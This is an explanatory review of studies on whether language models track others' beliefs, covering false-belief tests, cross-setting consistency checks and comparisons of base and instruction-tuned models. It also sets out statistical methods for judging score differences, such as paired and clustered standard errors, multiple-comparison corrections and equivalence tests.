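At the end of the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 2 13B gave the original location a higher probability than the new one when the sentence said what the mover, Marta, "thinks". It also leaned towards the original location when the other character, David, had been absent, as though his absence had given Marta a false belief. The wording had more than twice the effect of the absence, measured in log-odds. Of the other models in the study, only Pythia 14M, which is about a thousand times smaller, made the same kind of error. Olmo 2 13B was therefore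 worse at this task than most weaker models, although it was the best at the false-belief task.

The other set asked about plain facts. For the wine story, the four sentences to complete would be:

- At the start of the story, David put the wine in the ...
- At the end of the story, the wine was in the ...
- The person who put the wine in the garage was ...
- The person who moved the wine to the fridge was ...

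Olmo 2 13B was good at identifying the object's locations and naming the person who moved it. It learned to do this earlier in pretraining than the false-belief task, as one would expect if following beliefs depends on following events. But it could not say who had put the object in its first location. It favoured Marta over David throughout pretraining. Rivière and colleagues suspected that the different verbs, "put" and "moved", might be responsible, but they got the same result when they used "put" for both characters.

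This combination is strange, since David expects to find the wine in the garage only because he put it there and didn't see it move. A model that gets his belief right but attributes his action to Marta probably isn't deriving the belief from the events. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities, such as to absence and to the word "thinks", rather than a single underlying ability.

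These results have other possible explanations. They come from a model that had not yet learned to answer questions, and Laubrock's work on base models found that their answers can leave out information present in their internal states. Olmo 2 might represent who put the wine in the garage and still give Marta's name a higher probability, perhaps because she acted last. The passages also all come from twelve stories. Even so, a false-belief score from this model is weaker evidence that it tracks beliefs, because it makes the same kind of prediction for someone who can't be wrong.

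### One theory or several

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory of mind as a causal model, a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The account should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. It should also be abstract, so that it works for films as well as for fruit, and consistent, so that reasoning from minds to actions agrees with reasoning from actions to minds. A language model could meet this definition with an account quite unlike the one people use, as long as it was unified in these ways.

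Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which of two containers a fictional character, Jason, would open. Jason stands in the corner of a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside them but has beliefs about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. They tested all 243 combinations of belief, desire and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

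If Jason acts sensibly, he opens the box unless he believes that it contains only fruit he dislikes and that the basket has something he likes. "Box" is therefore the right answer 85% of the time, so a program that always says "box" does well. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with that program, with other simple programs that ignore Jason's beliefs or his desires, and with one that takes everything into account. GPT-4o's answers matched those of the last program most closely, which would be enough to pass most theory-of-mind tests.

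The researchers then moved Jason to a foreign film festival, where he doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so every case in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o applied the same account of how people choose in both settings, its predictions should match closely. They correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

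Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason in the opposite direction, for instance to infer what Jason believes from what he wants and which container he opened. The inferred beliefs matched fairly well across the two worlds, with a correlation of 0.78, but the inferred desires hardly matched, with a correlation of 0.18. When GPT-4o had to infer both together, the correlation was 0.39.

The last check compared GPT-4o's inferences with its predictions within each world. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's choice of the later film that he likes action films, then when told that he likes action films, it should predict that he will choose the later one. Many different beliefs and desires could explain the same choice, and this check accepted any that led GPT-4o to predict that choice. A stricter check compared GPT-4o's inferences with those calculated from its own predictions using probability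 theory. On both checks and in both worlds, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single causal model should produce.

I would give this design more weight than the individual numbers. It is debatable whether Jason should behave the same way in both worlds, since waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking across a room, and someone might well sit through a romance to avoid the wait. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use people as the standard, so the paper doesn't show how closely human predictions would match across the two worlds. The mismatch in inferred desires is harder to explain by the longer wait.

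The study also covers only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested that November. They expect other models to do similarly, but much stronger ones have come out since, and the result may not hold for them. It is still true that a model can give sensible predictions in one setting without having a general account of how minds work.

### Predicting a partner and playing against one

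All the tests so far ask a model about someone else. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this leaves out the most important part of theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. They call this *functional* theory of mind, and they call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind. People who can predict what a partner will do normally act on the prediction, but whether a language model does so needs checking.

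Their simplest example is a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. Against constant rock, a player should notice the pattern and then play paper every time. Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind by how often a model predicted the opponent's next move. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward a player missed by not playing the best possible moves:

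regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), added up over rounds *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *r*\*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who plays at random against constant rock gets 0 on average when they could have had 1, so their regret is about 1 per round.

They also calculated how much regret a model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction. For comparison, they included a simple program that predicts by counting the opponent's earlier moves.

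| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, had it used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |

Falcon 40B predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played barely better than random. Mixtral did better but still missed over half of the available reward, and the Llama 2 models also had a large gap between prediction and play. Riemer and colleagues point out that choosing each move equally often is the textbook strategy for this game because it protects against any possible opponent, but it makes no sense against this particular one.

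These are old models, and the gap may well be smaller in current ones. In SimpleToM, though, GPT-5 was still much better at saying what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do, which is a related failure to use available knowledge. The game is also limited as a test of theory of mind, because a program that counts moves, without representing its opponent's mind, did better than every language model at both tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can predict an opponent's move without acting on that prediction, but it provides very little evidence about whether models track beliefs.

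Success at persuading real people also doesn't by itself show that a model tracks their beliefs. In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, models did better than human persuaders at changing people's beliefs. The paper suggests that they may have done so through rhetoric, without explicitly reasoning about what the other person knew or wanted.

### What a wrong answer shows

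Critics of these tests fairly complain that a failure can be as ambiguous as a success. Hu and colleagues warn that adding complications to a story to defeat shortcuts can turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning. For example, a model with no particular difficulty with beliefs might get the story about Esther's present wrong because it lost track of a detail. Bloom and German made much the same point about three-year-olds and the Sally story.

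This explanation could account for many of the errors on the harder alterations in Nickel and colleagues' study. It is less convincing for the transparent container, which adds little to the story and arguably makes it easier, since the character can see what is inside. The flower on the suitcase is similar, although it requires some knowledge of how objects look in a room.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to separate these explanations. Its tool, PDDL-MIND, can give a model the events of a story as a structured list of actions, or give it a checked record of where everything is after each action. If the list alone fixes the errors, the model had trouble understanding the text. If the model also needs the record, it had trouble keeping track of events. Errors that remain even with the record are better evidence of trouble with beliefs, or with reasoning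 about situations that aren't real. A matched control question can also help separate these explanations, but it only shows whether the model knew one particular fact.

A second objection is that people might fail the altered stories too, though I don't think anyone in this debate has shown that they do. Nickel and colleagues didn't test people, but they say future work should. Hu and colleagues write only that Ullman's changes would "presumably be trivial for humans". Other results give reason for caution about that. The wording "thinks" misleads people about as much as it misleads the average model, and close to half of Trott's original participants got a control question wrong. People also did worse than Claude on the CoMMET stories like Leo's. But none of these results come from the altered stories, and until someone tests people on those stories, statements such as "models fall below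 human level" on them are guesses.

Even a success that looks robust may not remain good evidence. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which developers keep updating commercial models and published test stories can end up in the new training data. The model then passes those stories while working in the same way as before. A later version of a model may therefore beat an earlier one on Ullman's stories for reasons unrelated to beliefs. De Haan and colleagues wrote their own stories to avoid this problem.

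Researchers disagree about whether it matters how a model reaches its answers. Riemer and colleagues think it doesn't, so long as the model predicts people well and acts well on the predictions. Muchovej and colleagues reply that only a model with a real theory can be trusted to make reasonable judgments in situations far from its training data. Both positions seem right for different uses. If a model will only be used on stories like those in the test, its score is most of what one needs to know. The method matters a great deal if the model will be used in unfamiliar situations or has been retrained, because further training could raise the score by strengthening a shortcut. For example, making a model more sensitive to the word "thinks" would improve its answers about David when he was away, but worsen them when he had watched Marta carry the wine to the fridge.

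## How can a base model and its modified version be compared fairly?

A comparison between a base model and its modified version is informative only if it tests the same thing in both, and using the same prompt doesn't guarantee that. Given the prompt "Where will Sally look for the chocolate?", an instruction-tuned model answers, while a base model continues the text, plausibly with another comprehension question. The base model may therefore score badly without making a mistake about where Sally will look.

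Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, ran into this problem with a two-step prompt for false-belief questions. The model first lists the events that a character knows about, then answers from that list without seeing the rest of the story. They tried this on two base versions of Llama 2, with prompts written so that the right answer would be a natural continuation, but the models continued the question instead of listing events. Worked examples might have helped, but the study was about how models do without examples, so the researchers left base models out. That was reasonable for testing whether the two steps help, but measuring what instruction tuning changed requires a format that both models can use.

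### The format can decide which model wins

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether models can tell a likely event from an unlikely one, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences, and they also tried four prompts. Mistral 7B got these scores on sentences about two people:

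| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Ask which sentence is more plausible, 1 or 2 | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Define "plausible", then ask about one sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Ask whether each sentence is plausible, yes or no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's score by 9 points under the first method and raised it by 21 under the second. The other two model families in the study, Falcon and MPT, scored at chance on all four prompts, including the one that worked for Mistral, even though they scored well above chance when measured by sentence probabilities.

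A more recent study of many more models points the same way. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open models on ten collections of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question directly, then turned the possible answers into statements and checked which one the model found most probable. Instruction tuning made little difference to accuracy on the statements. But instruction-tuned models began to score higher on the direct questions than on the statements at smaller sizes than base models did. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn its preferences into answers. This fits Laubrock's finding that post-training can correct a model's answers when the information was already in its internal states.

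Neither study used theory-of-mind questions, and Bondielli and colleagues worded the end of the prompt differently for base and tuned models. When they scored the probabilities of the answer options after the original question, instead of as separate statements, the results followed the same pattern as the written answers. Log-odds therefore depend on the text that precedes the two words, so an unfinished sentence about David is a different test from a question about him.

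The format doesn't explain every difference between the two kinds of model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", and the instruction-tuned versions did much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice required arithmetic. Removing the instructions from the base models' prompt had little effect on the second task. The paper attributes the differences mostly to training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

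### Difficulties that have nothing to do with beliefs

Bloom and German argued that three-year-olds may fail the Sally story because of what it requires besides an understanding of false belief. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones, as they affect young children more than older ones.

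They tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, using a more and a less demanding version of each task. For number puzzles and trick problems, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the alternatives. For grammar, it either had to say which of two sentences was more correct or only had to give that sentence a higher probability. For predicting the last word of a passage, it either had to answer a question about which word was likely to come next or only had to predict the word directly.

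Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the advantage tended to be largest in the smallest models. The link with size was statistically significant for every task except the trick problems. Hu and Frank also used two of the tasks to test copies of one model, OLMo 7B, saved during pretraining. These copies showed the ability earlier in training when tested with the less demanding version.

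The study didn't test any instruction-tuned models or theory-of-mind tasks. Still, instruction tuning gives a model practice with the demands of a test format, so a demanding format probably exaggerates how much tuning improves the underlying ability. The risk of exaggeration is greatest with small models. Hu and colleagues cite the study to support their warning that altered stories may test more than theory of mind.

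### Templates, examples and step-by-step reasoning

A chat template is the fixed layout, with special markers, that shows a tuned model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Developers use it throughout instruction tuning, so a tuned model may do worse without it. Trott and colleagues deliberately gave base and tuned models the same unfinished passages. To check whether this was unfair to the tuned models, they tested all 21 again with each model's own template and a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" They supplied the start of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the", and compared log-odds as before. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve. The template therefore matters little on these passages, at least when the model doesn't have to write its own answer.

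*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the base model three worked examples because base models don't reliably follow instructions without them. In one experiment, it gave the tuned model the same prompt, so that only the weights differed, and the tuned model's score changed from what it had been with its own template. Using the same prompt isolates the effect of the weights, while using the tuned model's own template better shows how it will behave when people use it.

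Worked examples have their own side effects. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories like Sally's. Accuracy on true beliefs rose with up to four examples and then fell. Sap and colleagues think the peak occurred because the model tended to name the object's most recent location, which is the right answer when the character saw the move. The belief examples were split evenly between true and false beliefs, so imbalance wasn't the cause.

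Asking a model to reason step by step can change scores far more. Wilf and colleagues also used ToMi, with these results:

| Model and type of question | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, false belief | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5, true belief | 54.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5, where the object was or is | 100% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, false belief | 25.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4, true belief | 90.8% | 61.8% |
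| GPT-4, where the object was or is | 100% | 100% |

Telling the models to reason step by step halved GPT-3.5's false-belief score and nearly tripled GPT-4's, while true-belief accuracy moved in the opposite direction in both. This would happen if the instruction mostly changed which location each model tended to choose, pushing GPT-3.5 towards the current one and GPT-4 towards the original one. Averaged over the two kinds of belief, GPT-3.5 lost 5 points and GPT-4 gained about 10. These are old models, but the same shift could occur when a base model answers directly and its modified version writes out its reasoning.

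### A procedure

No single format is fair to both models, so it is better to use several and see whether they agree:

1. Choose a modified model made from the base model it will be compared with, so that the family and size are the same. If the developer has released copies from intermediate stages, test those too.
2. Give both models the same unfinished passages and compare log-odds.
3. Test each model again in its own best format. For a base model this will usually mean a few worked examples, and for a tuned model a question in its chat template. Choose the format using practice stories that aren't in the test, or the model that gets more attempts will have an advantage.
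4. Ask matched control questions in every format.
5. If the models write their answers, count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
6. Ask for each written answer several times.
7. Keep the result for every item, and decide before testing which comparisons matter and how large a change would be important.

If the modified model does better both by log-odds and in its best format, the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it does better only when it has to answer questions, it may just have become better at answering questions. Comparing a safety-removed model with its starting model is easier because both are instruction-tuned and use the same template. For that comparison, the fifth step matters most.

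Wilf and colleagues note that the Llama models often declined to answer, saying there was too little information, so the researchers added a line to some prompts telling the models not to do this. Refusals can push a score below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 2 7B scored 28.3% on ToMi's false-belief questions, although a tendency to name the object's real location may also have lowered its score. Some answers are also impossible to mark, as when one model said that Charlotte would look for a melon "in the front yard", where both containers were.

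In a hypothetical example, a model answers 110 of 200 two-option questions correctly, gets 50 wrong and declines the other 40. It scores 55% on all the questions, or 69% on those it answered. Researchers then remove its tendency to refuse. It gives the same 160 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 of them right. It now scores 65% by either method, which is 10 points higher if all the questions are counted both times, but 4 points lower if only answered questions are. The model's understanding of beliefs hasn't changed, but readers can see this only if the researchers report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

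Models need to answer each question several times because they usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two answers to each question reduces the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. Even unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Calculating log-odds involves no random choice of words, so it doesn't need repeating.

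Some researchers instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token. Miller advises against this unless that setting is what one wants to study. A model that would get a yes-or-no question right 51% of the time always gets it right at temperature zero, and one that would get it right 49% of the time always gets it wrong. The results are repeatable, but a tiny difference between two models can become a full-point difference on a question.

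### The difference in differences

Suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 60% on belief questions before further training and 66% afterwards. It may have improved at working out beliefs, or at reading stories and answering in the right form. Control questions about the same stories help separate these possibilities. Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 90 to 100% of the factual questions right when given examples, but only 55 to 60% of the belief questions, so its trouble with beliefs wasn't simply a failure to follow the story.

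To compare two versions of a model, one subtracts the change on the control questions from the change on the belief questions. This is the difference in differences:

(belief after − belief before) − (control after − control before)

If the belief score rose from 60% to 66% and the control score rose from 80% to 85%, the difference between the two gains is (66 − 60) − (85 − 80) = 1 percentage point. Whatever improved the control answers could also account for 5 of the 6 points gained in the belief score.

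This calculation assumes that better reading or answering raises both scores equally, which isn't always true. A model that already gets 98% of the controls right can gain at most 2 points on them, so a general improvement can look like an improvement in theory of mind. The controls should therefore be about as difficult as the belief questions, which is why MoToMQA's factual statements have complex grammar.

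Factual controls also can't detect a change in which location the model prefers. In Wilf and colleagues' results, GPT-4's false-belief score rose by almost 49 points while its factual score stayed at 100%, so the difference in differences is almost 49 points. But its true-belief accuracy fell by 29 points. Calculating the difference in differences from the average of the false- and true-belief scores avoids most of this problem.

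### How uncertain is a 6-point gain?

Suppose the belief test has 200 questions, so the model got 120 right before training and 132 after. What happened to the individual questions is as important as the totals:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 102 | 18 |
| **Wrong before** | 30 | 50 |

The modified model correctly answered 30 questions that the base model missed, and missed 18 that the base model answered correctly. To judge the gain of 6 points, we need its standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary if the researcher had chosen other questions of the same kind.

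The simplest method treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. Each score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. This gives 3.5 points before training and 3.3 after, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.3²) = 4.8 points.

But both versions answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which looks at the change on each question and so removes this shared difficulty. Each question scores +1 if the model gained it, −1 if it lost it and 0 otherwise. If *g* is the share gained and *l* the share lost:

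standard error = √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)/*n*) = √((0.15 + 0.09 − 0.06²)/200) = 0.034

The paired standard error is 3.4 points. (Miller's formula divides by *n* − 1, which hardly changes the result.) The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the data are consistent with both no change and a gain of 12 points.

The totals alone would not have been enough to work this out. A model that gained 12 questions and lost none would also have gone from 120 to 132, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the interval would run from 2.7 to 9.3. It therefore helps when researchers publish the result for every question.

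A difference in differences is even less certain. Suppose the model also answered 200 control questions, of which it gained 20 and lost 10. This 5-point change has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the two sets of questions come from different stories, the 1-point difference in differences has a standard error of √(3.4² + 2.7²) = 4.4 points and an interval of about −7.6 to 9.6. If they come from the same stories, it is better to calculate the difference in differences for each story and measure how much it varies between stories.

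### Versions of one story are not separate evidence

These standard errors assume that the questions are independent. The Trott passages are not independent, because they consist of only 12 stories with 16 versions of each. A model that has seen many texts about wine in fridges may do well on all 16 versions of the David story.

Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores on questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with each problem translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

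For groups of equal size, the clustered error is roughly the ordinary error multiplied by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of questions in a group and *r* is the correlation between the changes on two questions from the same group. If the 200 questions consist of ten versions of each of 20 stories, and *r* is 0.2, the paired error grows from 3.4 to 5.8 points, and the interval for the 6-point gain runs from about −5 to 17. With only a dozen stories, this method is imprecise and tends to underestimate the error.

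*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, together with all their paraphrases, and recalculating the result each time to see how much it varies. For the Trott passages, this would mean drawing whole stories. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small. Repeated answers to one question also need to be resampled together, since asking 200 questions four times doesn't produce 800 independent results.

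### Many comparisons

A researcher who compares four modified models with their base on five tests makes 20 comparisons. A difference is usually called significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed. If none of the models had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 64%.

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models for sensitivity to what David saw, so they would have expected about two false alarms if none of the models were sensitive. They used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value (the probability in the definition of significance) with 0.05/41, the next smallest with 0.05/40, and so on until one is too large. All 14 models they counted as sensitive passed this stricter test. A correction makes real but small changes harder to detect, so it helps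 to choose one or two main comparisons in advance.

### "Not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

The 6-point gain is not statistically significant, even without clustering, because its confidence interval includes zero. This doesn't show that the training had no effect on theory of mind, because a test like this one would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time if the true gain were 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would require around 515 independent questions. Detecting smaller changes would require many more, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point difference.

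An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, say 5 points, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. (The usual interval for this purpose is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) The margin is a judgment about what would matter in practice, so the researcher has to fix it before seeing the results. These invented results show how the two kinds of test can combine:

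| Change | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 12.7 | 0.3 to 11.7 | Undecided |
| +1 | 1.7 | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No change large enough to matter |
| +3 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | A real change, but too small to matter |
| +9 | 2.0 | 5.1 to 12.9 | 5.7 to 12.3 | A real change, larger than the margin |

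*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, which is a useful check because finding a difference there means something is wrong with the analysis.

Showing that nothing important has changed takes a lot of data. Suppose 24% of the model's answers switch between right and wrong, as in the example, but the gains and losses cancel out. With 192 independent questions, the 90% interval would run from −5.8 to 5.8 points, so even a measured change of zero would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The test would need about 820 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true change. The 192 Trott passages aren't independent because they come from 12 stories, so they can establish equivalence within 5 points only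 if very few of a model's answers change.

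## Does instruction tuning improve theory-of-mind scores?

Results from 2023 suggested that instruction tuning improves theory-of-mind scores. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) tested 11 language models, four base and seven instruction-tuned, and 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. Children aged seven and eight read first- and second-order versions of the Sally story and seven Strange Stories, in which someone lies, jokes or is sarcastic and the reader has to say why. Children aged nine and ten took the Imposing Memory test, which has true-or-false questions about nested mental states and about facts. Averaged over all the tests, no base model did as well as the children. Only larger instruction-tuned models came close or did better, and GPT-4 scored well above the rest.

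Van Duijn and colleagues compared instruction tuning to the way people reward children for cooperating in conversation, which means paying attention to what the other person knows and wants. They suggested that instruction tuning might strengthen the same capacity in a model because it rewards something similar.

Cooperative training could also backfire, according to a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that Hu and colleagues discuss. A cooperative listener assumes that people mention things for a reason. If a story mentions that a transparent bag of popcorn has "chocolate" on its label, a tuned model may give the label more weight than it deserves. (People also do worse on altered stories like this one, in an experiment by Strachan and colleagues that Hu and colleagues cite, though models do worse still.)

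Three of the four base models did beat the children on the first-order Sally story. The children averaged only 0.45 out of 1, partly because they had to type their answers and explain them to get full marks. The researchers also helped the base models by giving them the correct location before asking for the explanation, while the children and tuned models had to explain whatever answer they had given.

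Hu and colleagues raise the more serious problem that van Duijn and colleagues tested only Falcon in matching base and tuned versions, so the other comparisons mix the effect of tuning with differences in size, design and training text. For example, van Duijn and colleagues put GPT-4 at more than 340 billion weights, against 176 billion for the largest base model. In the Falcon pair, tuning brought no obvious benefit, and the tuned version failed every second-order question.

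Riemer and colleagues did compare matching versions, using three sizes of Llama 2 in the game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that never changes its move. Regret is again the reward missed per round, and random play gives about 1:

| Size | Correct predictions, base | Correct predictions, chat | Regret, base | Regret, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 95.6% | 94.3% | 0.972 | 0.904 |
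| 13B | 96.7% | 93.7% | 1.015 | 0.891 |
| 70B | 96.8% | 92.1% | 0.971 | 0.857 |

The instruction-tuned (chat) versions of Llama 2 predicted the opponent slightly worse than the base versions but played slightly better. The loss in prediction is larger than the margins of error. The gain in play is less certain, because the 95% intervals for base and chat overlap at every size. Riemer and colleagues find this pattern intuitive, since tuning trains a model to make decisions in an interaction and takes it further from its original task of predicting what comes next.

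### Forty-one models

Trott and colleagues had 41 open models complete the same 192 passages. The models came from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, Olmo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia. Pythia has only base models, while the other four families include both base and tuned versions. They then used a regression to estimate how accuracy depended on the number of weights, the amount of training text and whether the model was tuned.

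Of the three factors, only model size made a detectable difference to accuracy. A model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher on average. Size was a weak predictor, though. The three factors together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, and Olmo 2 13B scored higher than the larger Olmo 2 32B. The top score was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and the base and tuned versions of Olmo 2 13B were both at the top.

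The researchers also tested seven larger models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. All seven, including the three base models, were sensitive to what the character had seen, compared with only 14 of the 41 models in the main sample. So a model can acquire this sensitivity without instruction tuning. Tuned models had both the lowest score in this group (Mixtral, 57.8%) and the highest (Llama 3 70B, 73.4%).

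Tuning also made no detectable difference to how well a model's log-odds predicted people's answers. The best predictor, a tuned version of Olmo 2 13B, accounted for 26% of the variation between passages. A given passage tended to push models from the same family towards the same location, which suggests tuning leaves many of a base model's tendencies in place.

The raw averages look more favourable to tuning, but at least part of the difference probably comes from comparing different model families, which was Hu and colleagues' criticism of the 2023 study. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4% and the whole sample averaged 56.4%, so the 20 base models must have averaged about 53%, roughly 6 points below the tuned models. The base models include the whole Pythia family, which was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 2. Rivière and colleagues found that the Pythia models they tested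 stayed at chance on these passages whatever their size.

The regression doesn't rule out an effect of tuning. It compares tuned models as a group with base models as a group, rather than each tuned model with its own base, so other differences between models add noise. Trott and colleagues also give no confidence interval for the effect of tuning, so it is hard to say how large a gain they could have missed. Their follow-up with direct questions doesn't settle this, because they didn't ask the base models those questions.

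### One family, stage by stage

Rivière and colleagues tested Olmo 2 at successive training stages, which avoids comparing models from different families. In the 13B model, they report a marked improvement on false-belief passages that end in an action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the", and attribute it to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Accuracy on passages that ended in "thinks" changed very little from stage to stage.

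Rivière and colleagues consider the condition that improved to be the best test of theory of mind. In that condition, the right answer differs from the wine's real location, and the word "thinks" isn't there to hint at this.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same passages to test the idea that van Duijn had helped to propose in 2023. They also followed Olmo 2 through its training, with these results at the end of pretraining, before midtraining or any instruction tuning. The last column is the average of the other four:

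| Size | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 57% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 73% |

After instruction tuning, the smaller models did somewhat better on false beliefs, mainly because of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the largest model gained least. Accuracy on true beliefs mostly stayed the same, but it clearly fell for the 32B model, and for the 1B model on passages ending in an action. The gains don't come from training on the test passages, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the instruction-tuning data and found none of them.

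The 13B row makes the improvement look less impressive. Before tuning, that model got only 19% of the true-belief passages with "thinks" right, so it had plenty of room to improve. If tuning had made it better at following what David saw, we would expect this score to rise, but Rivière and colleagues found hardly any change.

A higher score after tuning may only mean that the model has become more inclined to name the original location. Suppose that before tuning, on passages ending in an action, the log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" are −0.5 when David was out during the move and −3 when he watched it. The model favours "fridge" both times, so it is wrong when he was out. If tuning adds 1 to both numbers, they become 0.5 and −2, and the model gets both passages right. But the gap is still 2.5, so what David saw affects the log-odds no more than before.

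If tuning had instead raised the first number to 0.5 and left the second at −3, accuracy would be the same but the gap would have grown to 3.5, a real increase in sensitivity. Log-odds can therefore distinguish two cases that accuracy can't. Rivière and colleagues plot the log-odds for each stage but don't report a test of whether the gap grew.

A shift towards the original location would also explain why the 1B and 32B models got worse on true beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed that such a shift is possible by causing one in Olmo 2 7B Instruct. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of passages that were identical except that one ended in "thinks" and the other in an action. They then added the difference, which they called a "think vector", to the model's activity while it read other passages.

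When passages ended in an action, adding the vector made the model more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. For each story, the researchers built the vector from the other 11 stories, so it could not contain that story's answer. The vector gives the model no new information about what David saw, yet it raises the score in the same condition that improved when developers tuned the 13B model. A gain in that condition alone is therefore weak evidence of better theory of mind, although this doesn't prove that tuning works the same way as the vector.

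### How the average can stay flat

A null result for average accuracy is compatible with a large gain in one condition, because each of the four conditions has 48 passages, a quarter of the total. Suppose tuning raised the 13B model from 54% to 75% on false beliefs with an action and changed nothing else. Its overall accuracy would rise from 64% to 69%. A regression on 41 very different models could easily fail to detect a 5-point gain, especially if other models gained less. If accuracy on true beliefs with an action also fell from 90% to 69%, overall accuracy wouldn't change at all.

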